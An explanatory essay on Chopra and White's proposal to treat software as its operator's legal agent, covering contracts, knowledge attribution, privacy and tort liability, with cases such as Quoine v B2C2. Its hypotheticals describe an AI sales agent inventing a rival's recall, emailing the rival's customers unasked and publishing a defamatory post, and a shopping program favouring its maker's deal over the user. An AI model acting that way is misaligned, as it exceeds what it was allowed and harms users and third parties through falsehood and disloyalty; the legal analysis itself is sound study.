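# Chopra and White's agency-law theory of artificial agents and its reception

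## Agency law and what the book proposes

In 2011 the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White published *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, a book about the legal position of software that acts for people and companies. Their question is on what legal ground a company is answerable for an act its software performs on its behalf when nobody at the company reviews that act.

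Software of this kind was already ordinary when they wrote. Chopra (2012), in *Concurring Opinions Online Symposium on A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, reprinted the book's introduction, which lists programs that buy and sell goods, decide who is eligible for healthcare benefits, process visa applications and trade on stock markets. Chopra and White call such programs artificial agents. The person or company on whose behalf one of them acts is its operator. (Later writers often say "deployer" for the same party.)

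Chopra and White want the law to treat capable software as its operator's legal agent, as a broker or an employee is. On the competing instrumentality view, software is a tool, and whatever a program does is simply the act of the person using it. How much their proposal would change depends on the law of agency.

### A purchasing clerk

Agency law deals with people who act through others. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules, an agency arises when one party (the principal) indicates that another (the agent) should act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees.

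Suppose a hotel employs a clerk to buy its supplies. The hotel is the principal, the clerk is its agent, and the linen company that sells to her is the third party. The hotel's manager tells her that she may spend up to $5,000 on an order, and she orders sheets for $3,000. The hotel now has a contract with the linen company and owes it the money, even if the manager never heard of the order. Kleinberger (2011), in the law textbook *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, gives a similar case in which a businessman never agreed to a contract himself, but one of his clerks allegedly did. Agency law determines whether the clerk's words count as the businessman's.

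The order for sheets fell within the clerk's actual authority. An agent has actual authority to do something when she reasonably believes, based on what the principal has told or shown her, that the principal wants her to do it. This authority can be express, like the spending limit, or implied, like permission to arrange delivery.

Now suppose that the hotel has for years paid for the clerk's $8,000 linen orders, and that the manager lowers her limit without telling any supplier. If she orders another $8,000 worth, she has no actual authority, but the hotel must still pay because she has apparent authority. The linen company reasonably believes that she may place the order, and its belief is traceable to the hotel's own conduct. Apparent authority requires both, so if the clerk had merely claimed powers that the hotel had never given any sign of granting, the linen company could not hold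 the hotel to the order on this ground. Even after the hotel dismisses the clerk, her orders can bind it for as long as suppliers can reasonably believe that she still buys for it.

What the clerk learns can also matter. If the linen company warns her that a batch of blankets is flammable, the hotel may be unable to plead ignorance later, because the law may treat her knowledge as the hotel's. Lawyers call this imputation. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, explains that it applies when the legal position between a principal and a third party depends on whether the principal knew some fact.

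The clerk in turn owes the hotel a duty of loyalty. She must act for its benefit in everything connected with her job, and she may not take a private commission from the linen company. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) illustrates the duty with a shopping program. A user wants an item for less than $500. The program finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the company behind the program has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, even though the purchase was under budget and the buyer might never hear of the cheaper offer.

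Finally, suppose the clerk injures a pedestrian through careless driving on her way to collect the sheets. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment. This liability is vicarious, meaning that the hotel is liable for the clerk's fault even if it was not at fault itself. The scope of employment includes assigned work and other conduct subject to the employer's control, but excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The rule covers only employees, meaning agents whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how they do the work. A broker who sells a house for its owner is the owner's agent but is often not an employee in this sense.

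Whether she is the hotel's agent therefore depends on the purpose in question. Kleinberger illustrates this with Mr. Jaggers, the lawyer in *Great Expectations*, who hands Pip money from an unnamed benefactor but refuses to carry Pip's thanks back. Jaggers seems to be the benefactor's agent for delivering money but not for receiving messages. The same applies to software, where contracts, knowledge and injuries also raise separate issues.

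*Artificial Agents*, a 2004 conference paper by Chopra and White, defines a legal person as an entity with legal rights and obligations. Such an entity can typically hold property and sue or be sued in its own name. Human beings are now generally legal persons, as are corporations and, under English admiralty law, ships. A legal agent, by contrast, is someone whose acts can change another's legal position. An entity can have one status without the other. A corporation is a legal person that can act only through agents. Roman slaves could make contracts on behalf of their masters even though they were not legal persons. Chopra and White propose that software also be treated as a legal agent without being a legal person.

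### The authors and the making of the theory

Chopra came to the subject from computing. His biography at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) lists degrees in mathematical statistics and computer science before a doctorate in philosophy. It also lists early work on the logic of belief revision, which concerns how a reasoner should change its beliefs given new information. In 2004 he was in the computer science department at Brooklyn College in New York, where he later became a professor of philosophy. White was then at the Financial Services Authority, which was Britain's financial regulator. The University of Michigan Press's page for *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* describes him as a lawyer and policymaker who specialises in technology and financial markets.

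Chopra and White built the theory in pieces, mostly before audiences of computer scientists. In their 2004 paper, presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, they compared five ways the law might account for contracts made by software, including treating the software as a legal agent or as a legal person. They concluded that contracts give no sufficient reason to make software a legal person. They were also cautious about agency, suspecting that the view of software as a tool would survive for some time "on grounds of convenience and justice" and that courts might turn to an agency analysis as the software became more sophisticated.

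Chopra and White next turned from contracts to knowledge. In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (2005), they asked when one can say that a program knows something, and when its principal should count as knowing it too. Two years later, they applied their answer to a then-current controversy in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, arguing that a company can violate its users' privacy even if only software reads their mail.

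Chopra then put the general case to the computing profession in an essay for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Chopra and White also published an article on contracts in the *Illinois Journal of Law, Technology and Policy*, which became the book's second chapter. By then they had dropped the caution of 2004. The legal scholar Josh Blackman (2012) quoted the article's abstract in a blog post with the same title as the book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. In the quoted passage, Chopra and White call granting artificial agents "a limited form of legal agency" the "most satisfying resolution" of the problem.

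The book's five chapters are organized roughly like the earlier work. Chapter 1 introduces agency and discusses the consequences of applying it to software. Chapter 2 covers contracts, and Chapter 3 covers knowledge. Chapter 4 covers tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. It treats software first as an instrumentality and then as an actor and agent, and then discusses the liability of suppliers and of the software itself. Chapter 5 discusses whether artificial agents could be legal persons.

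That last chapter has affected the book's reputation. The publisher describes Chopra and White as "arguing for the legal personhood of an artificial agent". Chopra objected to this reading during an online symposium on the book, held by the law blog *Concurring Opinions* in February 2012. He and White do hold that software could in principle qualify as a legal person one day. But Chopra (2012) explained to the participants in *Artificial Agents and the Law* that the changes they ask for now are modest. Treating software as a legal agent without personhood gets the same results in contracting, so they advocate that change first.

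### Three rules

The proposal itself comes to three rules, which Chopra had already set side by side in his magazine essay.

1. On contracts: a contract that an artificial agent makes within its authority is the operator's contract. A contract outside that authority does not bind the operator.
2. On knowledge: the law can attribute to the operator what its artificial agent learns while doing the operator's business, as it does with a human agent.
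3. On wrongs: the law can decide whether an operator is liable for harm done by its artificial agent by using the principles that already govern principals and their human agents, such as respondeat superior.

All three rules treat the operator like the hotel and the program like the clerk. The spending limit also has a counterpart in the program's authority, which Chopra and White understand as covering the contracts it has both the means and the instructions or permission to conclude. A sales program that may give discounts of up to 20 per cent has actual authority to sell at 15 per cent off. The operator may still be bound by a sale at 30 per cent off if the operator's own conduct has led the customer to reasonably believe that such discounts are available.

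Chopra and White worked within Anglo-American law, where judges develop doctrine case by case, and they meant their rules to extend what courts already do. In *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents*, Chopra (2012) conceded that the book is not a comprehensive theory, though its title may suggest one. Its purpose was to show how existing doctrines could be modified to start accommodating software. He thought this was how a legal theory gets built in a common law system.

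### The intentional stance

Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes about the principal's wishes, so the book's proposal needs an account of whether a sales program can believe anything.

Chopra and White draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and aims to it. An observer assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Suppose a program that bids in online auctions has instructions to get a camera for no more than $200, and someone else bids $160. An observer who has not read the program's code can ascribe to it the aim of winning the camera and the belief that the price is now $160, and correctly predict that it will bid again but stop once the price passes $200.

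People already attribute mental states to programs, like the customer in the book's introduction who says the shopping cart program "wants to know my shipping address". Chopra and White think courts should do the same and take such talk seriously. In their view, if a seller's program emails the buyer the correct details and updates the seller's records properly, it has done enough to count as having the states of mind the law requires. They say they do not see how else courts could decide such matters.

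This departs less from ordinary agency law than it may seem to. With humans, too, courts decide whether two people have become principal and agent by looking at their outward words and conduct, as a reasonable person would understand them. Kleinberger's example is Henry II of England, who cried out in frustration for someone to rid him of Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury. Four barons overheard him and killed Becket. On Kleinberger's analysis, they acted as Henry's agents even if he never meant it, because his private intention is irrelevant.

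The stance also means that Chopra and White don't have to show that software is conscious. In the 2004 paper they call it misguided to ask whether artificial agents have conscious experience, and they note that the law has never made consciousness a test of legal status. They do claim that software decides things, in whatever sense is needed to explain its behaviour. The book's conclusion, which Chopra (2013) quotes at length in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, describes artificial agents as taking actions they initiate themselves, for their own reasons.

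### Why change the law at all?

The tool view already makes a company answer for its software, so agency law isn't needed for that. The day before the 2012 symposium opened, Chopra gave two general reasons in *Artificial Agents and the Law* for wanting a different approach.

The first is that existing doctrine becomes less plausible as software improves. The tool view puts a hammer and an autonomous robot in one legal category. During the symposium, Chopra asked whether NASA would send a hammer to explore Mars and whether hammers can drive. The doctrine is least plausible in contracting, where courts look for an intention to make the contract and the operator may not know that the contract exists. Chopra grants that lawyers could keep the doctrine and accept the implausibility. Some may think this is worth it to keep their intuitions about what kind of thing a program is. He thinks the implausibility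 grows as the things in the category become less alike.

The second reason is that the change would protect people better. Here Chopra has two cases in mind, and they favour different people.

One argument for the agency view concerns the allocation of risk in contracts. Suppose a retailer forbids its pricing program to sell below cost, and a fault leads the program to sell $900 televisions for $9. If the program is treated strictly as a tool, the retailer is bound by every sale and can only try to recover its loss from whoever designed the program. On the agency view, the program had no actual authority to sell at that price. To enforce the sale, a customer would have to show apparent authority, meaning a reasonable belief, traceable to the retailer, that the program was entitled to sell at $9. This benefits the retailer, as the program's operator. Chopra doubts that economics should drive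 every change in legal doctrine, but he thinks agency law allocates the risk better here.

The other case is privacy, where Chopra thinks the argument is stronger and works against the operator. An email company whose software scans its users' messages may reply that nobody's privacy suffers because no human reads them. Chopra calls this the Google defence. It fails if the scanning program is the company's legal agent, because the law can then attribute what the program learns to the company, even if no employee ever opens the messages. Chopra and White argued in 2007 that what matters is what the program is able and empowered to do with the information.

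## When software's contracts and knowledge count as its operator's

On the traditional account, a contract needs two parties who agree on its terms and intend to be bound by them. Suppose an online store's sales program sells a laptop at a price the program calculated. The program is not a legal person, so the parties can only be the store and the buyer. But nobody at the store knows the price or that a sale took place, so it is hard to say what the store agreed to or how it could have intended to be bound. Chopra and White call this the contracting problem and go through five solutions in their 2004 paper.

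### Five solutions

The simplest solution is the tool view, under which every sale binds the store, whether the store intended it or not. This is stricter than the rule for human staff, where an employer can sometimes argue that an employee had no authority to make the sale. Most proposed legislation on electronic contracts took this approach when Chopra and White were writing.

Another solution relies on the unilateral offer, an offer to the whole world that anyone can accept by performing a specified act, as in a competition. The store would make a standing offer to honour the contracts that people make through its program, and a customer would accept it by using the program, much as one accepts a vending machine's terms by putting in a coin.

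The objective theory of intention, which dominates American contract law, supports a similar conclusion. Under this theory, courts consider a party's outward words and conduct rather than its private thoughts, as they do when deciding whether someone is an agent. A store that runs a sales program on its website gives every sign of agreeing to the sales the program makes.

Some scholars doubted that either doctrine could apply to programs that set the terms themselves. They argued that a store cannot assent to a price that it neither knows nor can predict. Chopra and White reply that autonomous behaviour need not be erratic. Like a good employee, an autonomous program can make a deal without its operator knowing of it and still act predictably and within limits. On their view, both doctrines cover autonomous programs unless a program behaves so erratically that a reasonable customer would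 not think the store agreed to the terms.

If the program is instead the store's legal agent, as the book proposes, the store can disclaim any sale that the program had neither actual nor apparent authority to make. The most radical solution also makes the program a legal person, so a buyer whose sale fell outside the program's authority could sue the program itself for claiming a power it lacked. Chopra and White doubt that buyers would lose much without this right, because people seldom rely on it against human agents.

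### One laptop at three prices

Chopra and White describe the effects of these solutions in general terms. The following example illustrates their rules but does not come from the paper. A store lists laptops at $900 each and instructs its program never to sell one for less than $800, a minimum that buyers cannot know about. The program sells one laptop for $850, one for $700 and one for $9.

| Solution | $850 | $700 | $9 | Whom the buyer can sue if the store won't deliver |
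|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Store must deliver | Store must deliver and bears the loss | Store must deliver and bears the loss | The store |
| Unilateral offer | Store must deliver | Store must deliver and bears the loss | Buyer loses the bargain | The store, except at $9 |
| Objective intention | Store must deliver | Store must deliver and bears the loss | Buyer loses the bargain | The store, except at $9 |
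| Legal agent | Store must deliver | Store bears the loss if the program had apparent authority; otherwise the buyer loses the bargain | Buyer loses the bargain | The store if the program had authority; otherwise perhaps the program's designer |
| Legal person | Store must deliver | As for a legal agent | As for a legal agent | The store if the program had authority; otherwise the program |

On the tool view, the store could bring a claim against the program's designer under their contract or product liability law. Legal personhood for the program would help the buyer only if the program had money to pay with. Even then, the buyer of the $9 laptop would struggle to show that the program had misled anyone about its authority.

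The tool view differs from the rest on the $9 sale, but it would agree with them if courts added a reasonableness requirement to it, a possibility Chopra and White mention. The $700 sale is harder because the program has disobeyed the store's instruction, yet a buyer sees a 22 per cent discount and has no reason to be suspicious. The unilateral offer and the objective theory both take the buyer's point of view, so the store bears the loss. Agency law probably gives the same result, because a store that puts a program on its own website to quote prices has led customers to trust those prices.

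In an ordinary online shop, then, treating the program as a legal agent changes little compared with the two milder doctrines. It could matter more when the program deals with strangers. Suppose a company's purchasing program sends an offer to a supplier that has never heard of the company. The offer states a budget of $50,000, but the program's real limit is $5,000. The company has given the supplier no sign that the program may spend so much, so it could deny that the program had apparent authority, just as the hotel could when its clerk merely claimed powers.

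Chopra and White left open which allocation of losses is most efficient. For human agents, Rasmusen (1995), in *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation*, proposes placing the loss on whoever could have avoided the mistake with the least effort or expense. Applied to the laptops, his principle puts the $9 loss on the buyer, who only had to look at the price, and the $700 loss on the store, which could have checked its program. An American court reasoned similarly in 1975 when it held a company to a deal made by an assistant manager who had no express, apparent or inferred authority for it. Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, reports that the court did so because nobody was better placed than the company to control its managers. A court that applied this reasoning to software would make the store deliver the $700 laptop even if the program had no apparent authority.

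### Why agency, and whose instructions?

The milder doctrines work well in the shop, but Chopra and White argued in 2004 that agency fits better. When a human clerk makes a contract, lawyers explain why it binds the employer by pointing to her authority, without imagining an offer to the whole world. In his magazine essay, Chopra added that the simpler solutions work less well when programs negotiate terms that no human reviews. Such a program does more than pass on its operator's offer, because its actions determine what the offer is.

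The agency view has its own difficulty, because it can be unclear what the program's instructions were. They are clear when the store sets an $800 floor. But suppose the store never set a floor, and its pricing formula produced a price of $700 because someone had entered bad data. One could say that the store never permitted such a price, or equally that the formula was the store's instruction and the program followed it. Chopra and White's definition of authority, which refers to the program's instructions or permission, does not settle which reading is right. If whatever the code does counts as authorised, the agency view becomes no different from the tool view.

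Scholz comes close to that result in one of her examples. The DAO was an investment venture run by code on a blockchain, and in 2016 a hacker exploited the code to take investors' money. Scholz argues that the law could treat the DAO as an agent that binds its investors through code, in which case they could not recover the money from the hacker. She accepts that this is harsh but defends it as an incentive to design such ventures carefully.

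Scholz proposes treating contracting algorithms as "constructive agents", which would apply the rules of agency without assuming that an algorithm is a person. She is less confident than Chopra and White about existing contract law. She thinks that when a company cannot foresee what its algorithm will agree to, it has only a general intention to make deals, and the resulting contracts are probably unenforceable. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that 47 American states have adopted, gives electronic contracts the same legal force as paper ones, so operators cannot escape a deal merely because software made it electronically. On Scholz's reading, however, whether a particular deal binds them still depends on ordinary private law.

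She expects companies to authorise their algorithms mostly by ratification, which means accepting a deal after the agent has made it. A company could show its intention to be bound by running a second program that reports on the first, by insuring against surprises, or by having a person approve each transaction. Human approval solves the contracting problem but gives up the automation that caused it. Ratification also has a drawback for the other party, because a store that can choose afterwards could keep its program's good bargains and drop the bad ones. Chopra and White propose granting authority in advance, which leaves the store no such choice.

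### What a program knows

Some legal questions, in contract and elsewhere, depend on what a party knew. To decide when a program knows something, Chopra and White started from an example by the philosopher Andy Clark. A passer-by asks whether you know the time, and you say yes while reaching for your phone. You don't have the time in your head, but you can get it at once and use it, and people ordinarily count that as knowing.

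Chopra, in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, quotes the analysis that the book builds on this. An artificial agent knows a proposition if and only if:

1. the proposition is true;
2. the agent has ready access to the information in it;
3. the agent can use that information to do its job; and
4. the agent got the information through a reliable process.

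In Chopra's example, someone says that Amazon knows their shipping address. The statement is correct if the address is right, the website's program can readily find it in a database, the program can use it to send books, and the address got into the database through sound code that checked the customer's entry.

Each condition can fail. If the customer has moved house, Amazon has a false address and so doesn't know where she lives. If the program could work out the address only through an impossibly long computation, it lacks ready access. If the address appears in a letter of complaint that the program can retrieve but can't turn into a shipping label, the program can't use it. And if a fault copies a stranger's address into her record, and that address happens to be hers too, the program has the right address only by luck and so doesn't know it.

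A court could test most of this by examining a database and watching what the program does, though the analysis leaves the court some discretion. Chopra notes that information can be more or less accessible, both physically and computationally, so what counts as knowledge depends on how strict the standard is.

The law then imputes the knowledge to the operator, just as it treated the hotel as knowing what its clerk had learned about the flammable blankets. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, an excerpt from the book, mentions that duties of confidentiality can restrict imputation. Rules such as those on medical privacy can also stop the law from combining everything that different parts of a corporation know.

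### The Google defence

When Google launched Gmail in 2004, its software scanned messages to choose advertisements to show with them. The blog post *No Worries, It's Just Processing* (2004) quotes the company's reassurance that "it's computers doing processing." Chopra discussed this defence in a 2014 essay in The Nation, *Computer Programs Are People, Too*, and noted that the American government had used it too. In 1995, federal prosecutors hunting a hacker had software search the email on Harvard's network, and said this invaded nobody's privacy because programs did the scanning. The National Security Agency offered a similar reassurance in 2013.

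Chopra applies his answer, that the operator shares its scanning program's knowledge, to the US Wiretap Act, which makes it a crime to intercept electronic communications intentionally and then to use or disclose their contents. If Gmail's advertising program is Google's legal agent, he argues, its scanning is an interception, and Google uses the contents knowing how it got them. (He credits the transfer of knowledge to respondeat superior, but that rule concerns liability for wrongs. Imputation is the rule he needs.)

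How much the argument achieves depends on the privacy law in question. Chopra himself says that the scanning would clearly violate existing laws if courts simply treated a program's actions as those of the company running it, but the tool view already treats them that way. Agency adds something only where a law depends on knowledge, because a tool has no knowledge to attribute to its operator. For example, the California statute that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, invoked against Gmail in 2004 covers "learning the contents or meaning" of a message. European privacy law applies to the mere processing of personal data, so the Google defence fails there without any theory of what programs know.

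The four conditions also limit what the company knows. A program that matches advertisements to the word "Paris" can use the fact that a message mentions Paris, but it may be unable to use the fact that the writer is planning to leave her husband. If so, neither the program nor Google knows about her plan. In their 2007 paper, Chopra and White predicted that as software got better at extracting meaning from text, the law would become more likely to attribute knowledge of users' affairs to companies.

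A friend of Chopra's, whom he calls JW, objected that a machine scan is less intrusive than a human reading. The law already recognises something like this for police dogs. People accept dogs sniffing their luggage at airports more readily than officers rifling through it, and they are troubled by a sniff because of what the dog's handler learns. JW doubted he would mind a dog's alert if no officer were there to interpret it.

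In *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?*, Chopra replied with a version of the example in which the dog is a robot. The robot detects cocaine on a bag and sends the owner's photograph to a facial recognition system, which finds a match and triggers the closure of his bank accounts and the immobilisation of his car. The owner is in serious trouble although no human has learned anything. Chopra had already described a more ordinary case in *The Nation*, in which a credit card company's program judges a customer's purchases high-risk and cuts off the card by itself.

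This is a good reply to the claim that only human knowledge can hurt anyone. It is weaker as a defence of the Gmail argument, because the machines harm the robot dog's victim, while a Gmail user gets an advertisement. JW could agree that the law should regulate automatic account closures and still think a scan with no such consequence is a minor intrusion. Chopra would answer that safeguards have to apply "upstream", before anyone can tell what a program will do with the data.

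### Whose knowledge counted in Singapore

Several of these questions later came before the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over 13 cryptocurrency trades that two sets of programs made overnight in April 2017. B2C2, a trading firm, sold the cryptocurrency ether on an exchange run by Quoine. Its director Maxime Boonen had written most of its trading program and given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, so that it could keep running when the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price from. Quoine then changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its own programs, which stopped placing orders. With few orders left on the exchange, Quoine's system wrongly classed two customers as unable to cover their loans and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine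 cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The judges agreed that the programs had made contracts, even though neither side knew of them at the time. The majority drew on a 2007 English case about software that sold insurance policies automatically, in which the court held that an insurer using the software undertook to be bound by the policies the software generated. This is close to the unilateral offer solution, and the Singapore majority did not need to call either side's program a legal agent.

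Quoine's main defence was that its customers had bought by mistake, and that B2C2 knew or should have known it. B2C2's staff had been unaware of the trades, so the majority had to decide whose knowledge mattered. It chose that of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. It asked whether he had set his price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and meaning to take advantage. The trial judge had found that he set it mainly to protect B2C2, and the majority upheld the contracts. Its reasoning on knowledge was an additional ground, because it also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about any term of the contract.

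Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that it would have been obvious to any human watching that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. Mance would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances at the time of the trades. The majority called a similar approach artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without anyone making a final check.

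Nobody in the case considered that the program itself might have known something. The trial judge had ruled this out. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* quotes him as saying that such programs "have no mind of their own" and comparing them to a blender. Chopra and White's analysis would probably not have won the case for Quoine anyway. B2C2's program could detect that the exchange was short of orders, because that triggered the fallback price, but nothing suggests that it had any information about the customers' mistake. The two approaches would give different results if a program tracked prices on other exchanges and used them in its trading. On Chopra and White's view, such a program would know that it was selling at 250 times the market rate, and so would its operator, even if the programmer had never imagined such a sale.

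The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019), commenting on the trial judgment, thought the case might have been much harder if B2C2's software had set its own price limits. A court could then question the programmer at length without finding out why the program had set a price of 10 bitcoin.

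## Liability for harm done by software

People harmed by software often never chose to deal with its operator, so there is no agreement to settle who bears the loss, and tort law has to decide. In their chapter on the subject, Chopra and White again distinguish between software as a tool and software as an agent. If the software is a tool, the victim must rely on negligence or product liability, and so must show that someone was at fault or that a product was defective. If it is an agent, the operator can be liable for what it did under respondeat superior.

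### A false answer about a rival's chairs

The following example does not come from the book. An office furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions on its website. The agent runs on a model that the shop licenses from a developer. A customer asks how the shop's chairs compare with a rival's. The agent replies that the rival recalled its chairs last year because their backs snapped. In fact, the rival has never recalled a chair. The customer cancels an order for 200 of the rival's chairs, and the rival sues for defamation.

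If the agent is an instrument, the rival can argue that the shop was negligent. The rival would have to show that a reasonable business would have taken more care, perhaps by testing the agent on questions about competitors or by forbidding it to discuss them. This is easy to show if the shop had already seen the agent invent recalls and left it running, but hard if the shop had tested the agent thoroughly and never seen it happen.

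The rival can also try a product liability claim against the developer, but this area of law developed for other kinds of harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites American rules that make commercial sellers liable for defects in "tangible personal property", and it is not obvious that a chatbot qualifies. *Servers and Waiters* (Cofone, 2018) adds that American tort law treats economic harm differently from physical harm. The rival has lost sales and reputation but has suffered no physical harm.

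So the rival may recover nothing if the shop and the developer both took reasonable care. But if a human salesperson had made up the recall, the shop would be liable no matter how carefully it had chosen and trained her. Respondeat superior would remove this difference if it applied to software.

Respondeat superior applies only to employees, so the rival would need to show that the shop has an employer's control over how the agent works. The shop can write the agent's instructions, restrict its topics, read every conversation and switch it off, which is more control than a manager has over a salesperson. But the shop may be unable to retrain the model, which would leave some control with the developer.

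The agent must also have committed a wrong. A salesperson who invented a recall, or repeated a rumour without checking it, would herself be liable to the rival. Whether software can be liable in this sense is the hardest question in the analysis, so this section assumes for now that it can.

The wrong must also fall within the scope of employment. The false answer does, because answering questions about chairs is the agent's assigned work. It makes no difference that the shop never authorised a false answer, just as it made no difference that the hotel never authorised its clerk's careless driving.

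If the rival can show all this, the shop's careful testing is no defence.

Suppose instead that the agent, trying to sell more chairs, emails the rival's customers about the invented recall. Nobody told it to email anyone, but it is still pursuing the shop's business, so a court would probably treat this as within the scope of employment.

The result changes if the agent answers a question about delivery times and then publishes a blog post accusing a local journalist of taking bribes. If a salesperson did this for reasons of her own, lawyers would call it a frolic, meaning a substantial departure from her job. The shop would not be vicariously liable, and the journalist would have to sue the salesperson. If software does it, there is no salesperson to sue, so the journalist is left with claims in negligence and product liability, as on the instrument view.

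It may also be hard to say whether the agent was on a frolic, since the test depends on whether the employee meant to serve the employer. Chopra and White would presumably apply the intentional stance and ask which aim best explains what the agent did. That works for the emails, which make sense as an attempt to sell chairs. But taking the stance means assuming that the system is behaving rationally, so it helps least when the system malfunctions, as it may have done with the blog post.

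### Does more autonomy make agency law fit better?

Kolt (2025), citing page 121 of Chopra and White's book, suggests in *Governing AI Agents* that agency could be a matter of degree, so that the more autonomous a system is, the stronger the case for applying agency doctrine to it. Cofone similarly places AI agents on a continuum between tools and people. For Cofone, an agent's position depends on how unpredictably it responds to its surroundings and how far people treat it as human, but not on whether it has a body.

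The chair example supports the idea up to a point. If the shop's website only displayed entries from a database, a false recall notice would be traceable to whoever typed it in, and negligence law could apply to that person. But there may be no such person when an agent composes its own answers.

Simon Chesterman reaches the opposite conclusion in *We, the Robots?* (2021), which Kolt quotes. He argues that agency "ceases to be useful" where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, and the hardest cases involve systems acting beyond their users' control or direction.

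Chesterman's point is too broad as an objection to respondeat superior. Authority matters for contracts, but an employer is liable for any tort an employee commits within the scope of employment, even through acts the employer has forbidden or never imagined. The point therefore does not help the shop with the false answer, and probably not with the emails. It does apply to the blog post, because there the agent acted entirely outside its job.

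Another legal scholar, Matthew Oliver, argues in a passage Kolt also quotes that because vicarious liability depends on control, operators could avoid it by failing to control their programs. The rule for human employees partly answers this concern, since a right to control is enough for liability. A shop that never reads its agent's conversations still has the right to read them. The rule helps less when the operator rents an agent that only the developer may alter.

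### A wrong without a wrongdoer

Chesterman's more serious objection is that agency is "actively unhelpful" here because it presumes that the AI system itself bears some responsibility. Respondeat superior requires a tort by the employee, and a tort is a breach of a legal duty. Under current law, as Mukherjee and Chang put it, an AI system bears no duties "and therefore incurs no direct liability". If the shop's agent owed the rival no duty, it committed no tort for which the shop could be liable.

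The book's other two rules avoid this problem because software can do an agent's job in those areas without being a legal person. A purchasing clerk can bind her hotel to a contract without owing the linen company anything, and the hotel can be treated as knowing what she knows even if she has done nothing wrong. Tort doctrine, however, needs something that software lacks because it is not a legal person. Chopra and White do discuss the liability of the artificial agent itself, and Kolt lists those pages among works interested in holding AI agents directly accountable, at least under certain conditions. But software that can neither owe duties nor own money is a poor candidate for direct liability.

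*Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on private law, accepts that AI cannot commit a tort and proposes that legislators create a form of vicarious liability for it in commercial settings. The argument rests on a principle the chapter calls tech-impartiality, under which the law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that creates the same level of risk as the old one, and victims should not lose rights because a business has replaced its employees with software. The chair example fits this argument because, without such a statute, the shop can reduce its liability for false statements by replacing its sales staff with software.

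A statute of this kind would still have to define when software has behaved wrongfully. The obvious test is whether a human doing the same job would have committed a tort. The statute would also apply only in commercial settings, so it would leave out private users, such as someone whose personal AI agent defames a neighbour.

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, reaches a similar result by rethinking tort doctrine. Huberman would hold the people and companies that deploy autonomous machines liable for harm the machines cause in the course of deployment, and would classify the machines as "pure legal agents", a new legal category without personhood. This is close to Chopra and White's position, but Huberman openly treats the category as new, whereas they hoped to extend existing doctrine.

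### Standards for an agent with no intentions

The law may not need a wrongdoer to have a state of mind. Gervais and Nay, as summarised by the law firm Jones Walker, point out that courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. In their view, legal intent is functional, so software's lack of a human mind need not end the inquiry. This is a good answer to the objection that the shop's agent cannot defame because it cannot mean anything, but it does not explain how the agent could owe the rival a duty.

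Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, avoid that problem by placing every duty on people and companies. They compare AI programs to agents that lack intentions but create risks, and they would hold the people who design and use these programs to objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone intended. Depending on the activity, the standard might be reasonable care, strict liability or the very high level of care required of a trustee. They would also have the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In general, they argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

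Ayres and Balkin's own treatment of defamation seems to depart from this principle. They reject the comparison between a language model and a careless journalist, because the law expects journalists to investigate their sources, while a model only generates text in response to prompts. They instead compare the model to a defectively designed product. Designers would have to choose training data carefully, filter out potentially harmful content, test the system and keep it up to date. A warning that answers may be wrong would not excuse a careless design. But a developer and a shop that had taken all reasonable care would escape liability for the invented recall, even though the shop would be liable if a salesperson had invented it.

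Ayres and Balkin's approach has the opposite effect for public figures. In the United States, a public figure who sues a human speaker for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. Ayres and Balkin explain that this rule exists so that people will not censor themselves for fear of being sued. Software has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin would ask only whether the people behind it took reasonable care. A politician could therefore win more easily against the operator of a chatbot than against a newspaper columnist.

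Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for strict liability modeled on respondeat superior. She describes AI systems as "judgment-proof" agents, a term that usually refers to people with too little money to pay what a court awards. When such an agent causes harm, its principal pays, and the agent has no further legal role. Lior borrows Balkin's example of the golem, the clay creature of Jewish legend. The rabbi is its principal and is liable for the damage it does.

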